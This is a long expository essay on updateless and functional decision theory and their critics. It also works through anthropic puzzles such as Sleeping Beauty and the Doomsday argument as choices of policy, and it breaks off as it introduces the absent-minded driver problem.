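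The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it is right with probability p, whichever policy the agent has. Paying then averages $50 + $5,000p, and refusing averages $100 + $5,000(1 − p). Paying averages more once p exceeds 0.505, which is about the accuracy needed for one-boxing to average more than two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Nesov set up the problem so that neither future offers nor an earlier contract could justify paying. The offer will never come again, and the agent hears of it only after the coin toss. An agent that pays loses $100 for a benefit it would have received only if the coin had landed the other way. Nesov left readers to decide whether paying counts as winning.

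In a symmetrical version, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents who pay end up $9,900 ahead every time, and agents who refuse get nothing. The objection that payers gain only in a world that didn't happen no longer applies, but a committed two-boxer can still say that the $10,000 was already settled and that handing over $100 did nothing to earn it.

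Commenters under Nesov's post pointed out a different weakness by imagining a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original one. Let q be the agent's starting probability of meeting the rival instead. Paying gains $4,950 × (1 − q) on average and refusing gains $10,000 × q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. An agent already facing the original predictor must therefore still consider how likely it was at the start to meet the rival. One commenter thought it obviously wrong to use old probabilities when better ones were available. At the very least, the theory takes its starting probabilities for granted, and in a case like this later evidence can't make up for bad ones.

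### The 2010 repair

In 2010 Dai found a problem that his own algorithm couldn't reliably solve. Someone copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 has to estimate what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both choices look worthless. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both choices look equally good. Copy 1 might as well choose A, but copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

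Dai's repair, UDT1.1, is to choose the whole policy at once. Before looking at its input, the agent considers every function f that assigns an output to each possible input. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a function in place of a single input and output:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the function f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X). In the copying problem, two of the four functions give the copies different letters. These two are tied, but both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same function. Each then returns the letter that function gives for its own number.

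LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which the old version can fail even without a tie. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently after the other result. Under the old version, the agent takes $10 if it expects that it would have taken $10 after the other result, whereas under the repaired version it always takes $20.

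One participant in the discussion of the repair denied that the old algorithm was at fault, arguing that if M already implied that copy 2 would answer B, copy 1 would answer A and the problem would be solved. Another called this cheating, since it puts the solution into M by hand. Neither could settle the dispute by running the algorithm, because Dai hadn't said how M works. Almost any success or failure could be attributed to M.

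The repair also works only for copies with the same code and preferences. Dai had hoped that agents with different goals could reach fair outcomes by considering how their choices were logically connected. After finding that this wasn't always enough for an agent and its copy, he suspected that what he had hoped for might be unachievable.

### What the algorithm leaves blank

In the 2009 post, M comes from a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow forms beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. Dai acknowledged that this subroutine was a placeholder. He called logical uncertainty an open problem and described even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as temporary. McAllister also leaves open how much of the world-programs' code M can inspect.

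The other large gap concerns preferences. People care about friends, health and money, but Dai's agent needs preferences over the execution histories of programs. Dai named translating one faithfully into the other as a second major open problem. The difficulty doesn't show in the worked examples because the programmer has already put a variable for the agent's bank balance into the world-program, which nobody has done for the real universe. A commenter on the post added that people can use their preferences but can't state them in full, so they have nothing complete to translate.

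A related difficulty is deciding which world-program to write. Readers pointed out that one description of a problem can correspond to several programs that lead to different choices. The program depends on which computations the programmer treats as equivalent to the agent's own, and there is no general rule for deciding which ones are.

What the theory leaves unspecified matters more when one applies the theory more widely. Dai suggested that by default it should allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists physically. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics and reasonable beliefs about any part of it that its choices might affect, which is far more than an agent needs when playing for $100 with a known predictor.

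### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a close relative of Dai's proposal for an academic audience. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers which output would lead to the best outcome. When two physical systems compute the same function, both depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes the match between their answers as logical rather than causal.

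This gives one-boxers a way to distinguish Newcomb's problem from Nozick's case of a hereditary disease whose gene also inclines people towards academic life. A good predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so the agent should imagine the prediction changing along with the choice. The gene has no such model, so the agent should treat it as fixed. Someone who follows FDT can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and still choose an academic career in Nozick's case.

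Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, as Dai's repaired algorithm does. FDT differs from Dai's approach mainly in how the agent works out the consequences of its options. It uses something like a causal diagram that includes the decision function. According to Soares, as quoted in the LessWrong entry, Dai would rather work out the consequences by conditioning a probability distribution that covers logical facts.

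Both approaches have trouble with counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. A function that returns "one box" on some input does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it returned "two boxes" supposes something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that supposition may well be contradictory.

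In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published objections he had first made as a referee for a philosophy journal. He notes that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, they usually do it to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasons this way, supposing that the theory recommends two boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He also asks whether the theory's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to one problem were different.

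The comparison with twin primes doesn't really answer him. Mathematicians can explore both sides of the conjecture because they don't know which is impossible, whereas an agent that has worked out its own choice already knows that the alternatives are impossible.

### What a blank placeholder shows

The LessWrong entry calls a robust theory of logical uncertainty essential to a full formalisation of UDT, because the agent doesn't know in advance what it does in every possible world. But *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) explains the theory without mentioning logical uncertainty. It describes the essence of UDT as choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility before conditioning on anything. When asked, AlephNeil said that logical uncertainty wasn't needed to explain what UDT is.

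Both can be right. AlephNeil draws each problem as a tree of possible events, in which some branches depend on the player's strategy whether or not the player has carried it out. The person drawing the tree decides in advance who predicts whom. The table for counterfactual mugging also takes this as given, so it needs no probabilities about mathematics. The agent needs such probabilities when it isn't given the tree and must work out for itself which parts of the world depend on its output.

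A causal decision theorist with limited time also needs some account of logical uncertainty, for instance to bet on a distant digit of pi. Unlimited computing power would remove that need without affecting the rest of causal decision theory, but it would create a problem for Dai's algorithm. An agent that knew every logical truth would know what S returns on X, so supposing that it returns something else would be a contradiction. UDT therefore relies on logical uncertainty to compare options.

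UDT and its relatives have that dependence, but a rival theory might avoid it. Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do. This looks promising for people, who seldom know exactly how they decide. It would be less help to Dai's agent, which has access to its own source code and could in principle work out which kind of agent it is.

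Another reason not to read too much into the blanks is that they include a translation of preferences. If needing a theory of logical uncertainty showed that logical uncertainty shares a core with decision theory, needing a translation of preferences would show the same about human values, which nobody counts among the three linked problems. Dai's construction proves that one important decision theory can't be completed without an account of logical uncertainty. Other decision theories may not need one, and the missing account may not have much in common with the theory that uses it.

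### Acts and dispositions

Many philosophers object, more basically, that updateless decision theory addresses the wrong question. It may show which dispositions a designer should build into an agent, but not that the agent's acts are rational when it performs them.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer whose program will publish a damaging secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. Someone disposed to pay loses $1,000 for certain, while someone disposed to refuse loses $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the blackmail letter and the program is already running. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

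Schwarz thinks this is insane. In his version, the victim can prevent ruin by paying a dollar once, and is certain never to face blackmail again. Refusers are less likely to receive such letters, but that doesn't help someone who has already received one. He concedes that neither he nor his opponents can prove their view from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that FDT agents do better. In a case they take from Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will rescue him only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 in town. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory gives him a reason to pay once he is in town, and the driver can tell, so she leaves travellers who follow either theory to die. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas a causal decision theorist who expected problems like this would choose to become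 a different kind of agent. Some defenders of causal decision theory accept that consequence.

Schwarz replies that "doing better" depends on what one compares. Among people who have already received the blackmail letter, those who pay do better. FDT agents come out ahead only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent receives such letters. He agrees that this matters to an engineer, but he thinks a fairer test of a decision theory is how well it handles a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. An engineer could also get much of the benefit by changing what the agent cares about, since a proud agent who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse blackmail under causal decision theory too.

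Schwarz also argues that FDT can make agents worse off even over a lifetime. In his example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them, and he is miserable. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. Schwarz objects that this notion of dependence is tailored to their theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack a precise definition of fairness.

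Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, similarly complains that authors across the field often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander measures a theory's performance by how a population would fare if all its members were made to follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one in which each agent maximises a model of its own counterfactual utility. Defining performance this way makes the comparison clearer, but it won't end this dispute, because making people follow a theory changes their dispositions, and Schwarz denies that the best disposition always produces the rational act.

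The case that opponents of FDT cite most often comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two boxes. It can see that the left box holds a bomb that will kill it painfully if it takes that box, while the right box costs a small fee. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box, and it errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box because an agent with that policy almost always avoids the fee and almost never dies. But this agent can already see that it is in one of the rare cases where the policy is fatal.

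One can reply by giving up the claim that such acts are rational at the time. Nearly everyone agrees that it would often be wise to bind oneself in advance to refuse blackmail, if one could. A person could go further and commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who keeps this commitment acts as FDT recommends, and can admit while reaching for the bomb that the choice is terrible for them. On this view, FDT is a theory of commitment, and it competes with causal decision theory much less than its original proponents supposed.

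This seems the best way to make sense of the dispute, though it has a drawback. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist has reason to commit only to influence predictions that have not yet been made. In counterfactual mugging, according to the LessWrong entry, a causal decision theorist will commit to paying before the predictor scans them but will refuse to commit afterward, even if they don't yet know how the coin landed. Supporters of the commitment view answer that nobody has predicted human beings closely enough for this to matter. That answer is reasonable for humans, but not for a program whose code other people already have.

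The scope of the promise is also unspecified. To keep it, the agent must work out what would have happened if it had been committed to something else, including how every predictor and copy would have responded. Dai assigned this task to his mathematical intuition subroutine, so treating the theory as one of commitment leaves the same part of it unspecified.

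## Anthropic puzzles worked as choices of policy

Halfers and thirders disagree about how confident Sleeping Beauty should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Someone who chooses policies updatelessly doesn't have to settle this disagreement. They need only the undisputed probabilities Beauty had on Sunday and a way to compare the outcomes of different policies.

### Betting on tails

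Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, the researchers offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell one waking from another, so she will buy at all of them or at none. Let the price be x dollars. If the coin lands heads, a policy of buying costs her x. If it lands tails, she buys twice and gains 2(1 − x). On Sunday the policy is therefore worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

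so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar. A thirder, who gives tails a probability of 2/3, would value a single ticket at the same amount.

Now suppose Beauty regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people, since neither will remember the other, and cares how well they do on average. After tails, each gains 1 − x, so their average gain is also 1 − x. The policy is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and she should pay no more than half a dollar, as a halfer would. Neither calculation uses a probability of heads on waking, and the two prices differ only because Beauty values money differently in the two cases.

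It is tempting to reason backwards and say that a Beauty who pays 2/3 must be a thirder. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that this doesn't work, because the price also depends on her decision theory. A causal decision theorist ignores her other waking, since buying a ticket today doesn't cause her to buy one on the other day. An evidential decision theorist takes buying today as evidence that she buys on both days. For a Beauty who adds up her winnings, the highest acceptable prices are:

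| Probability of heads on waking | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

An evidential halfer and a causal thirder buy the same tickets, and both do what Beauty would have wanted on Sunday. The evidential thirder pays too much because she counts the second tails waking twice, first by raising the probability of tails and then by doubling the winnings. When a ticket costs 75 cents, she expects on waking to gain about 8 cents by buying, although on Sunday she would have expected the same policy to lose 12.5 cents.

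Besides total or average winnings, a gambler might care about how fast her wealth grows. In *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), Beauty bets on Sunday and again at each waking, following the Kelly criterion, which maximizes that growth rate. Her bets then look equally good on Sunday and on waking, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong built a general method out of calculations like these. He calls it anthropic decision theory and describes it as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. He takes no side between SIA and SSA. In his view probability is the wrong tool here, partly because Dutch book arguments can't distinguish the two assumptions. He relies on three principles instead:

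- **Anthropic diachronic consistency.** An agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future self won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences.
- **Irrelevant outside details.** If identical agents face the same choices with the same probabilities and the same consequences, they should decide the same way, however the situation came about.
- **Irrelevant inside details.** Copies that must choose alike have linked decisions. If two situations allow the same linked decisions, with the same value for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both.

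Consistency alone is enough for the Beauty who works out her policy on Sunday. The second principle deals with a variant by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which there is no Sunday. A machine called the incubator tosses a coin and creates one person if it lands heads or two if it lands tails, each in an identical room, so nobody existed earlier to make a commitment. Armstrong imagines that Beauty wakes up with her knowledge and preferences intact but no memory of her life before Monday. She would have no reason to pay to get those memories back while she decides about the ticket, because nothing in them bears on the decision. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the earlier life took place, and people from the incubator should buy at the same prices as Beauty.

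The third principle is the most controversial, and Armstrong needs it only for selfish agents. A causal decision theorist can object that linking decisions implicitly brings in evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that even causal decision theorists would want everyone else, including their own future copies, to follow the principle. That makes it a good rule to impose on others, but it doesn't give a causal decision theorist who is already in the room a reason to obey it.

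These principles give the following prices:

| What the buyer cares about | Highest price | Whose odds |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, such as the number of paperclips in the world | 2/3 | Thirder |
| The total welfare of everyone, or of all copies | 2/3 | Thirder |
| The average welfare of the copies | 1/2 | Halfer |
| Itself, where an identical copy can count as itself | 1/2 | Halfer |
| Itself, where only its own body counts | 2/3 | Thirder |

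An altruist who averages over other people as well as copies falls in between. With Ω other people in the world, the break-even price is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This is 50 cents with nobody else, 57 cents with one other person, about 65 cents with ten, and close to 2/3 of a dollar with many. SSA has a similar weakness, since its answers move towards those of SIA as the reference class grows. Armstrong thinks the resemblance is useful because it replaces the halfer's awkward question of who belongs in the reference class with the question of whom Beauty cares about, which she can at least try to answer.

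Armstrong had earlier given selfish agents only the price of 1/2. Beluga, a LessWrong contributor, challenged this in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* by imagining a gnome placed in each of the incubator's two rooms before the coin toss. Each gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its room. A human is certain to appear there after tails but has only an even chance of appearing after heads. By ordinary Bayesian updating, a gnome that sees a human gives tails a probability of 2/3, so it advises a selfish human to pay up to that much. The gnome existed all along, so its reasoning isn't anthropic, and it's hard to see why the human should ignore its advice.

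One can make the same argument without gnomes by giving the possible people names. Armstrong uses Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. There is a probability of 1/4 that the coin lands heads and only Beauty exists, 1/4 that it lands heads and only Snow White exists, and 1/2 that it lands tails and both exist. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she is indifferent to what happens when Snow White is alone, so buying is worth

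¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

and she pays up to 2/3. But she might instead regard an identical woman who exists in her place as herself. Then Snow White's loss after heads counts as hers too, the zero becomes −x, and the price falls to 1/2. In ordinary life there is only one candidate for being oneself, so nobody has had to decide which kind of selfishness they have. This is a fair point about selfishness, but it also means that "selfish" doesn't pick out a single bet.

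Armstrong extends the method to agents who aren't identical by letting them choose what to believe about each other. A linking is a restriction on the decisions two agents can jointly make, such as "we will decide alike". It is self-confirming if the agents make it true when they both believe it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming but "we will decide differently" is not, because they decide alike even when they believe they won't. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility with the starting probabilities. Armstrong sets aside how different agents should divide the gains from cooperating, which is close to the problem that had discouraged Dai about agents with different goals.

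### The Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument

Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. In the thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the universe down to two possibilities, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. Nothing they know favours either. They are preparing an experiment to test which is right when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the larger universe almost certain. He will bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even in the face of strong experimental evidence.

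Armstrong first notes that a larger number of observers doesn't by itself justify the philosopher's enormous odds. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, he would be no more likely to find himself in the larger one. Suppose instead that the smaller universe has one and the larger has a trillion trillion, all thinking the same thoughts. If they care about total welfare, they should bet at those odds, because in the larger universe all of them win. The philosopher bets this way because more people collect if the larger universe is the real one, not because he knows something the physicists don't. The only oddity left is the familiar one of letting huge stakes outweigh small probabilities.

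Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, and the paradox disappears. That holds only if he would count an identical philosopher as himself. If he cares only about his own body, he reasons like the Beauty who ignores worlds where Snow White is alone. He is sure to exist in the larger universe but has only a tiny chance of being the one philosopher in the smaller, so he bets at the extreme odds too. Beluga saw that the presumption returns for selfish agents on this view but didn't consider it a strong objection.

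In Dai's own version, which he worked through in 2009, the experiment costs a dollar. If people skip it and assume the larger universe, but the smaller one is real, a power plant built on the wrong theory will explode and kill someone. Judged from the start, a policy of skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question, and Dai concluded that updateless decision theory turns anthropic problems in general into ethical ones. One reader preferred to pay the dollar because he cared only about whichever universe is real, and he inferred that he must implicitly reject SIA. Another objected that people should base their morality on what they believe about the world, not the other way round. The second reader has a point, since people's moral preferences don't seem to be evidence about the size of the universe.

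The Doomsday argument depends on SSA and seems to show that humanity will die out soon. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Being born now would be unremarkable if there will be 200 billion people in all, but surprisingly early if there will be 200 trillion. Someone who reasons as if drawn at random from all humans should therefore shift probability towards the smaller total. SIA cancels this shift because it gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers.

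To turn this into a decision, Armstrong takes an event X, with probability p, that would ensure humanity's survival and bring the total population to Ω. Without X the total stops at a smaller number, ω. Another event, Y, has the same probability and nothing to do with survival. The agent may have a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. For an agent who cares about average welfare, they are worth:

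- coupon on X: p/Ω
- coupon on Y: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

The coupon on Y is always worth more than the coupon on X. If p is one half and survival would make the population ten times larger, it is worth 5.5 times as much, although the two events are equally probable. The agent prefers to be paid when there are few people, because a pound then raises the average more. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent expects humanity to die out. Agents who care about total welfare value the coupons equally.

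Armstrong's treatment removes the alarm about extinction, but it replaces the Doomsday argument more than it answers it. An average utilitarian who knew exactly who and when they were would prefer the same coupon, so the calculation doesn't depend on self-locating uncertainty. People who find the argument persuasive also want to know how long humanity is likely to last, and they can't learn that from the choice between coupons.

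### Yudkowsky's coloured rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later developed functional decision theory with Soares, reacted to Dai's algorithm in 2009 with both congratulations and alarm. He described a coin toss in which tails produces one person in a red room, while heads produces one copy in a red room and a googolplex of copies, or 10^(10^100), in green rooms. An updateless agent that wakes in a red room bets as if tails had a probability of one half, because its output there affects one person whichever way the coin fell. Yet seeing red seems to be overwhelming evidence for tails, since almost all the copies produced by heads would see green.

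Yudkowsky thought this amounted to either accepting SIA or rejecting anthropic reasoning entirely, depending on one's point of view. SIA gives one half because each outcome contains one observer in a red room. Someone who rejects anthropic reasoning also says one half, because there would have been a person in a red room either way. He called the result a huge bullet to bite, and didn't yet see what it meant for belief.

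Armstrong's results suggest a further option, in which the agent cares about the average winnings of everyone created after the coin toss. After heads, a loss in the red room has almost no effect on the average, so the agent will pay nearly a dollar for a ticket on tails, just as if it had used SSA to conclude that tails was nearly certain. Updateless choice leads to the odds Yudkowsky described only for agents who give each person's winnings the same weight in both worlds.

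In *Forcing Anthropics*, Yudkowsky gave an opposing case, in which a coin toss puts either a billion copies of an agent in green rooms and one in a red room, or the reverse. A copy that wakes in a red room would find it very hard not to think that the toss probably put a billion copies in red rooms. Choosing a policy leads to a bet that matches this intuition. The agent's output in a red room affects a billion people in one case and one person in the other, so it bets at a billion to one. Adding and averaging across people give the same answer here, because both results of the toss produce the same number of people.

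He then found a case where updating leads to trouble. A coin toss determines the colours of twenty rooms, each holding a copy of the same person. Heads gives 18 green rooms and 2 red ones, and tails gives 2 green and 18 red. Yudkowsky asks everyone in a green room whether he should give $1 to each person in a green room and take $3 from each person in a red one. He does it only if they all agree. The copies care about one another, and each one in a green room gives heads a probability of 90%:

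- after seeing green: 0.9 × (18 − 6) + 0.1 × (2 − 54) = +$5.60
- before the experiment: 0.5 × (18 − 6) + 0.5 × (2 − 54) = −$20

So they will agree to a deal that they would earlier have wanted to refuse. This can happen even without altruism between copies. Suppose agreement creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails. Before seeing green, an agent that cares only about paperclips expects to lose one by agreeing, but after seeing green it expects to gain 0.6 of a paperclip. Yudkowsky took this to show that agents which update on anthropic evidence will want to alter themselves to stop doing so. But he was uncomfortable with giving up such evidence altogether, because without it he saw no way to rule out being a Boltzmann brain, a brief accidental arrangement of matter that happens to have a person's experiences. One reply was that an updateless agent needn't rule this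 out. It can act as if it were an ordinary person because good decisions achieve very little in a Boltzmann brain.

Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should take only its share of responsibility. Someone in a green room is one of 18 people deciding after heads, but one of two after tails. In the paperclip version, the expected value of accepting is then 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2, or −0.1, so the copies refuse, as they should. Yudkowsky disliked the idea at first, but it works because dividing by the number of people who decide cancels the update.

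A commenter named Psy-Kosh then rebuilt the dilemma without copying. Twenty people who know who they are each draw a marble from a bucket, which holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse. Everyone who draws green faces Yudkowsky's question, and the calculation gives the same result. Anyone holding a green marble should clearly be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an extremely good point.

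This matters for the supposed link between anthropic reasoning and decision theory. The dilemma arises because the green-holders make one decision together, and there are nine times as many in one case as in the other. If each had a separate bet on one paperclip against three, agreeing would look good both before and after the draw, and nobody would need to ignore their marble. So the dilemma is about how people who choose alike should use their evidence. Uncertainty about who one is adds nothing to it, although copies make such cases easy to construct.

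### Where the preferences come from

Critics complained early on that updateless decision theory had only moved the anthropic problem. One commenter found it ironic that Dai had invented the theory to understand anthropic reasoning but had mostly hidden the problem. Dai replied that he had said openly that the theory converts anthropic problems into ethical ones.

By 2023 Dai was less comfortable with this approach, and *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists anthropic reasoning among the theory's unsolved problems. The theory implies that approaches such as SIA and SSA amount to different preferences, which he says "seems to sidestep the problem". He asks whether that is correct and, if so, where the preferences come from. Most people have never formed a preference between the total and the average winnings of their copies. Someone who has to invent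 one might well do it by asking which copy they are likely to be, which returns them to the original anthropic question.

Supporters can rightly say that there is nothing special about a choice that depends on values. A commenter gave the example of an agent, A, who guesses how a fair coin landed. If A correctly says heads, A wins $100, and if A correctly says tails, two strangers win $100 each. What A should say depends on how much A cares about the strangers. But the probability of heads is one half whatever A cares about, so the example also shows that a bet can depend on values even when the probability doesn't. Armstrong's table therefore doesn't rule out a correct answer to what Beauty should believe.

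Selfish preferences are harder to accommodate. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers someone who is about to be copied and knows that one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person wants that copy to choose the two units for the other, because they might turn out to be either. Afterwards the copy, if it is selfish in the same way, takes the one unit. Such an agent would want to change its own values before being copied. Dai objects that indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now", are unstable once an agent can examine and alter them.

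Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value its own perceptions, as AIXI, an idealised learning agent, does. It could have a fixed goal that includes a detailed description of itself. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each new observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Dai thinks only the fixed description is stable, but people aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter replied that an agent doesn't need a description because it can point to itself as whoever is located here, just as a computer's memory address locates data without describing it. This explains how selfishness is possible, but each copy that points to "whoever is here" picks out a different person, which causes the conflict.

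A person who discovers that their values have this structure could freeze their current values. They could also decide that it was a mistake to let observations change what they care about, and return to an earlier set of values. Returning to the values they had before their first observation would leave them with no selfish values. Dai doesn't know which is right. He said in 2023 that the updateless theory avoids the difficulty only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values, whereas humans seem to have them. Armstrong's two kinds of selfish buyer don't resolve this difficulty, because he has to specify what each cares about in every possible world before he can calculate a price.

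### What an observer should expect to see

More concretely, the commenter who accused Dai of pushing the problem under the rug pointed out that someone who goes through many experiments with copying will see some results more often than others, and wanted a theory that predicts how often. If the copies are programs, the frequencies might depend on the thickness of the computer's silicon wafers or only on the program, and preferences don't seem relevant to which is true.

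Dai replied that an outsider can already say which copies will remember which frequencies, and that remembered frequencies can be a poor guide to action. In his example, experimenters make two extra copies of a subject labelled A. Before seeing their labels, the three guess whether they are A. The experimenters then copy each of them again and give a piece of cake to each new copy of someone who guessed correctly. At the end of the round they delete everyone except the original A and start again. The survivor remembers having been A every time, yet guessing "not A" is better because two copies then get cake instead of one.

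The commenter called it cheating to delete observers to change a frequency. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills the subject the first time it lands heads. A subject who survives remembers only tails, but it was still right to expect heads half the time before each toss. Similarly, only a third of all the copies that learn their label in Dai's experiment are A. Dai's example shows that memory can mislead a gambler, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to predict. Beauty can follow the best policy for buying tickets and still wonder whether the coin she is about to see shows tails.

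### A defence of updating

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) argues that agents should form anthropic beliefs and then act on them, even if they accept evidential decision theory. Combining anthropic updating with that theory has a bad reputation because of the overpaying thirder, and a Dutch book by the philosopher Rachael Briggs makes the problem worse. In one version, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. At each waking she can take another that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. The Sunday bet is favourable for anyone. An evidential thirder also likes the waking bet, because she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win twice if the coin landed tails. If she takes every bet, she loses $4.70 however the coin lands.

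DiGiovanni answers that an agent can only choose among the options it has. If Beauty can make a binding decision on Sunday, she will see that the bets together are a sure loss and commit to refusing the later ones. If she can't, the Sunday bet is already settled when she wakes, and she thinks tails is likely enough to make the new bet worth taking. On Sunday she would have preferred a different policy, but she makes this choice after waking. Supporters of updateless choice will reply that they reject exactly this attitude, and DiGiovanni accepts that he can't refute someone who takes their principle as basic.

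DiGiovanni's stronger argument is that avoiding the sure loss isn't a good reason to give up SIA, because whether Beauty suffers the loss depends on her decision theory and on how much she cares about her other wakings. A thirder who follows causal decision theory avoids it. If avoiding the loss were a reason to give up SIA, people would have to adjust their confidence about the coin according to how altruistic they were and how far they trusted evidential decision theory. DiGiovanni calls this bizarrely ad hoc, and can't think of another subject in which people let their beliefs follow their values.

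He also thinks SIA and SSA have support that doesn't depend on betting. The probability that one would make a certain observation in a given world is the probability that one would exist there, multiplied by the fraction of that world's observers who make the observation. If one was bound to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the result is SSA with all observers in the reference class. If one was more likely to exist in a world with more observers, the result is SIA. The dispute is then about how likely one was to exist, a question that is no easier to answer but is not about anyone's preferences.

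The combination still has implications that are hard to accept. A commenter imagines an agent that wants to give as much as it can to charity and can buy a $10 ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. If the ticket wins, the agent plans to make 1,000 copies of itself, all with its present evidence. Under SIA, the 1,001 observers in the winning world raise the probability of winning to about 91%, so the ticket seems to be worth $91, even though making copies doesn't improve the ticket's chance of winning. DiGiovanni agrees that managing one's evidence like this is counterintuitive, but doesn't think it adds a new kind of objection, since evidential decision theory already has odd results in cases without copies.

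Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments. Most agents that can modify themselves would choose to become updateless, so most future agents would descend from ones that had stopped updating. He found it strange that almost nobody would use the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni replied that those agents wouldn't update because their predecessors had bound them not to, and that nobody has bound him. Dai then asked which starting point a person should adopt. Someone might resolve today that once they have worked out that updateless choice is correct, they will use today's probabilities. By then, they could equally well say that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about the subject, and use the probabilities they had at that age. DiGiovanni sees no mistake to correct, because he no longer has the point of view he had at fifteen. Dai thinks the matter is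 open, since people don't run a fixed decision theory that could tell them how far back to go.

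## Theorems linking self-locating beliefs to decision rules

If Sleeping Beauty adds up her winnings from every awakening, a thirder who uses causal decision theory and a halfer who uses evidential decision theory will pay the same price for a ticket. Beauty would have chosen that same price on Sunday. Game theorists and computer scientists have proved similar results for a wide range of problems, starting with the absent-minded driver problem.

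### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this when he makes his plan.

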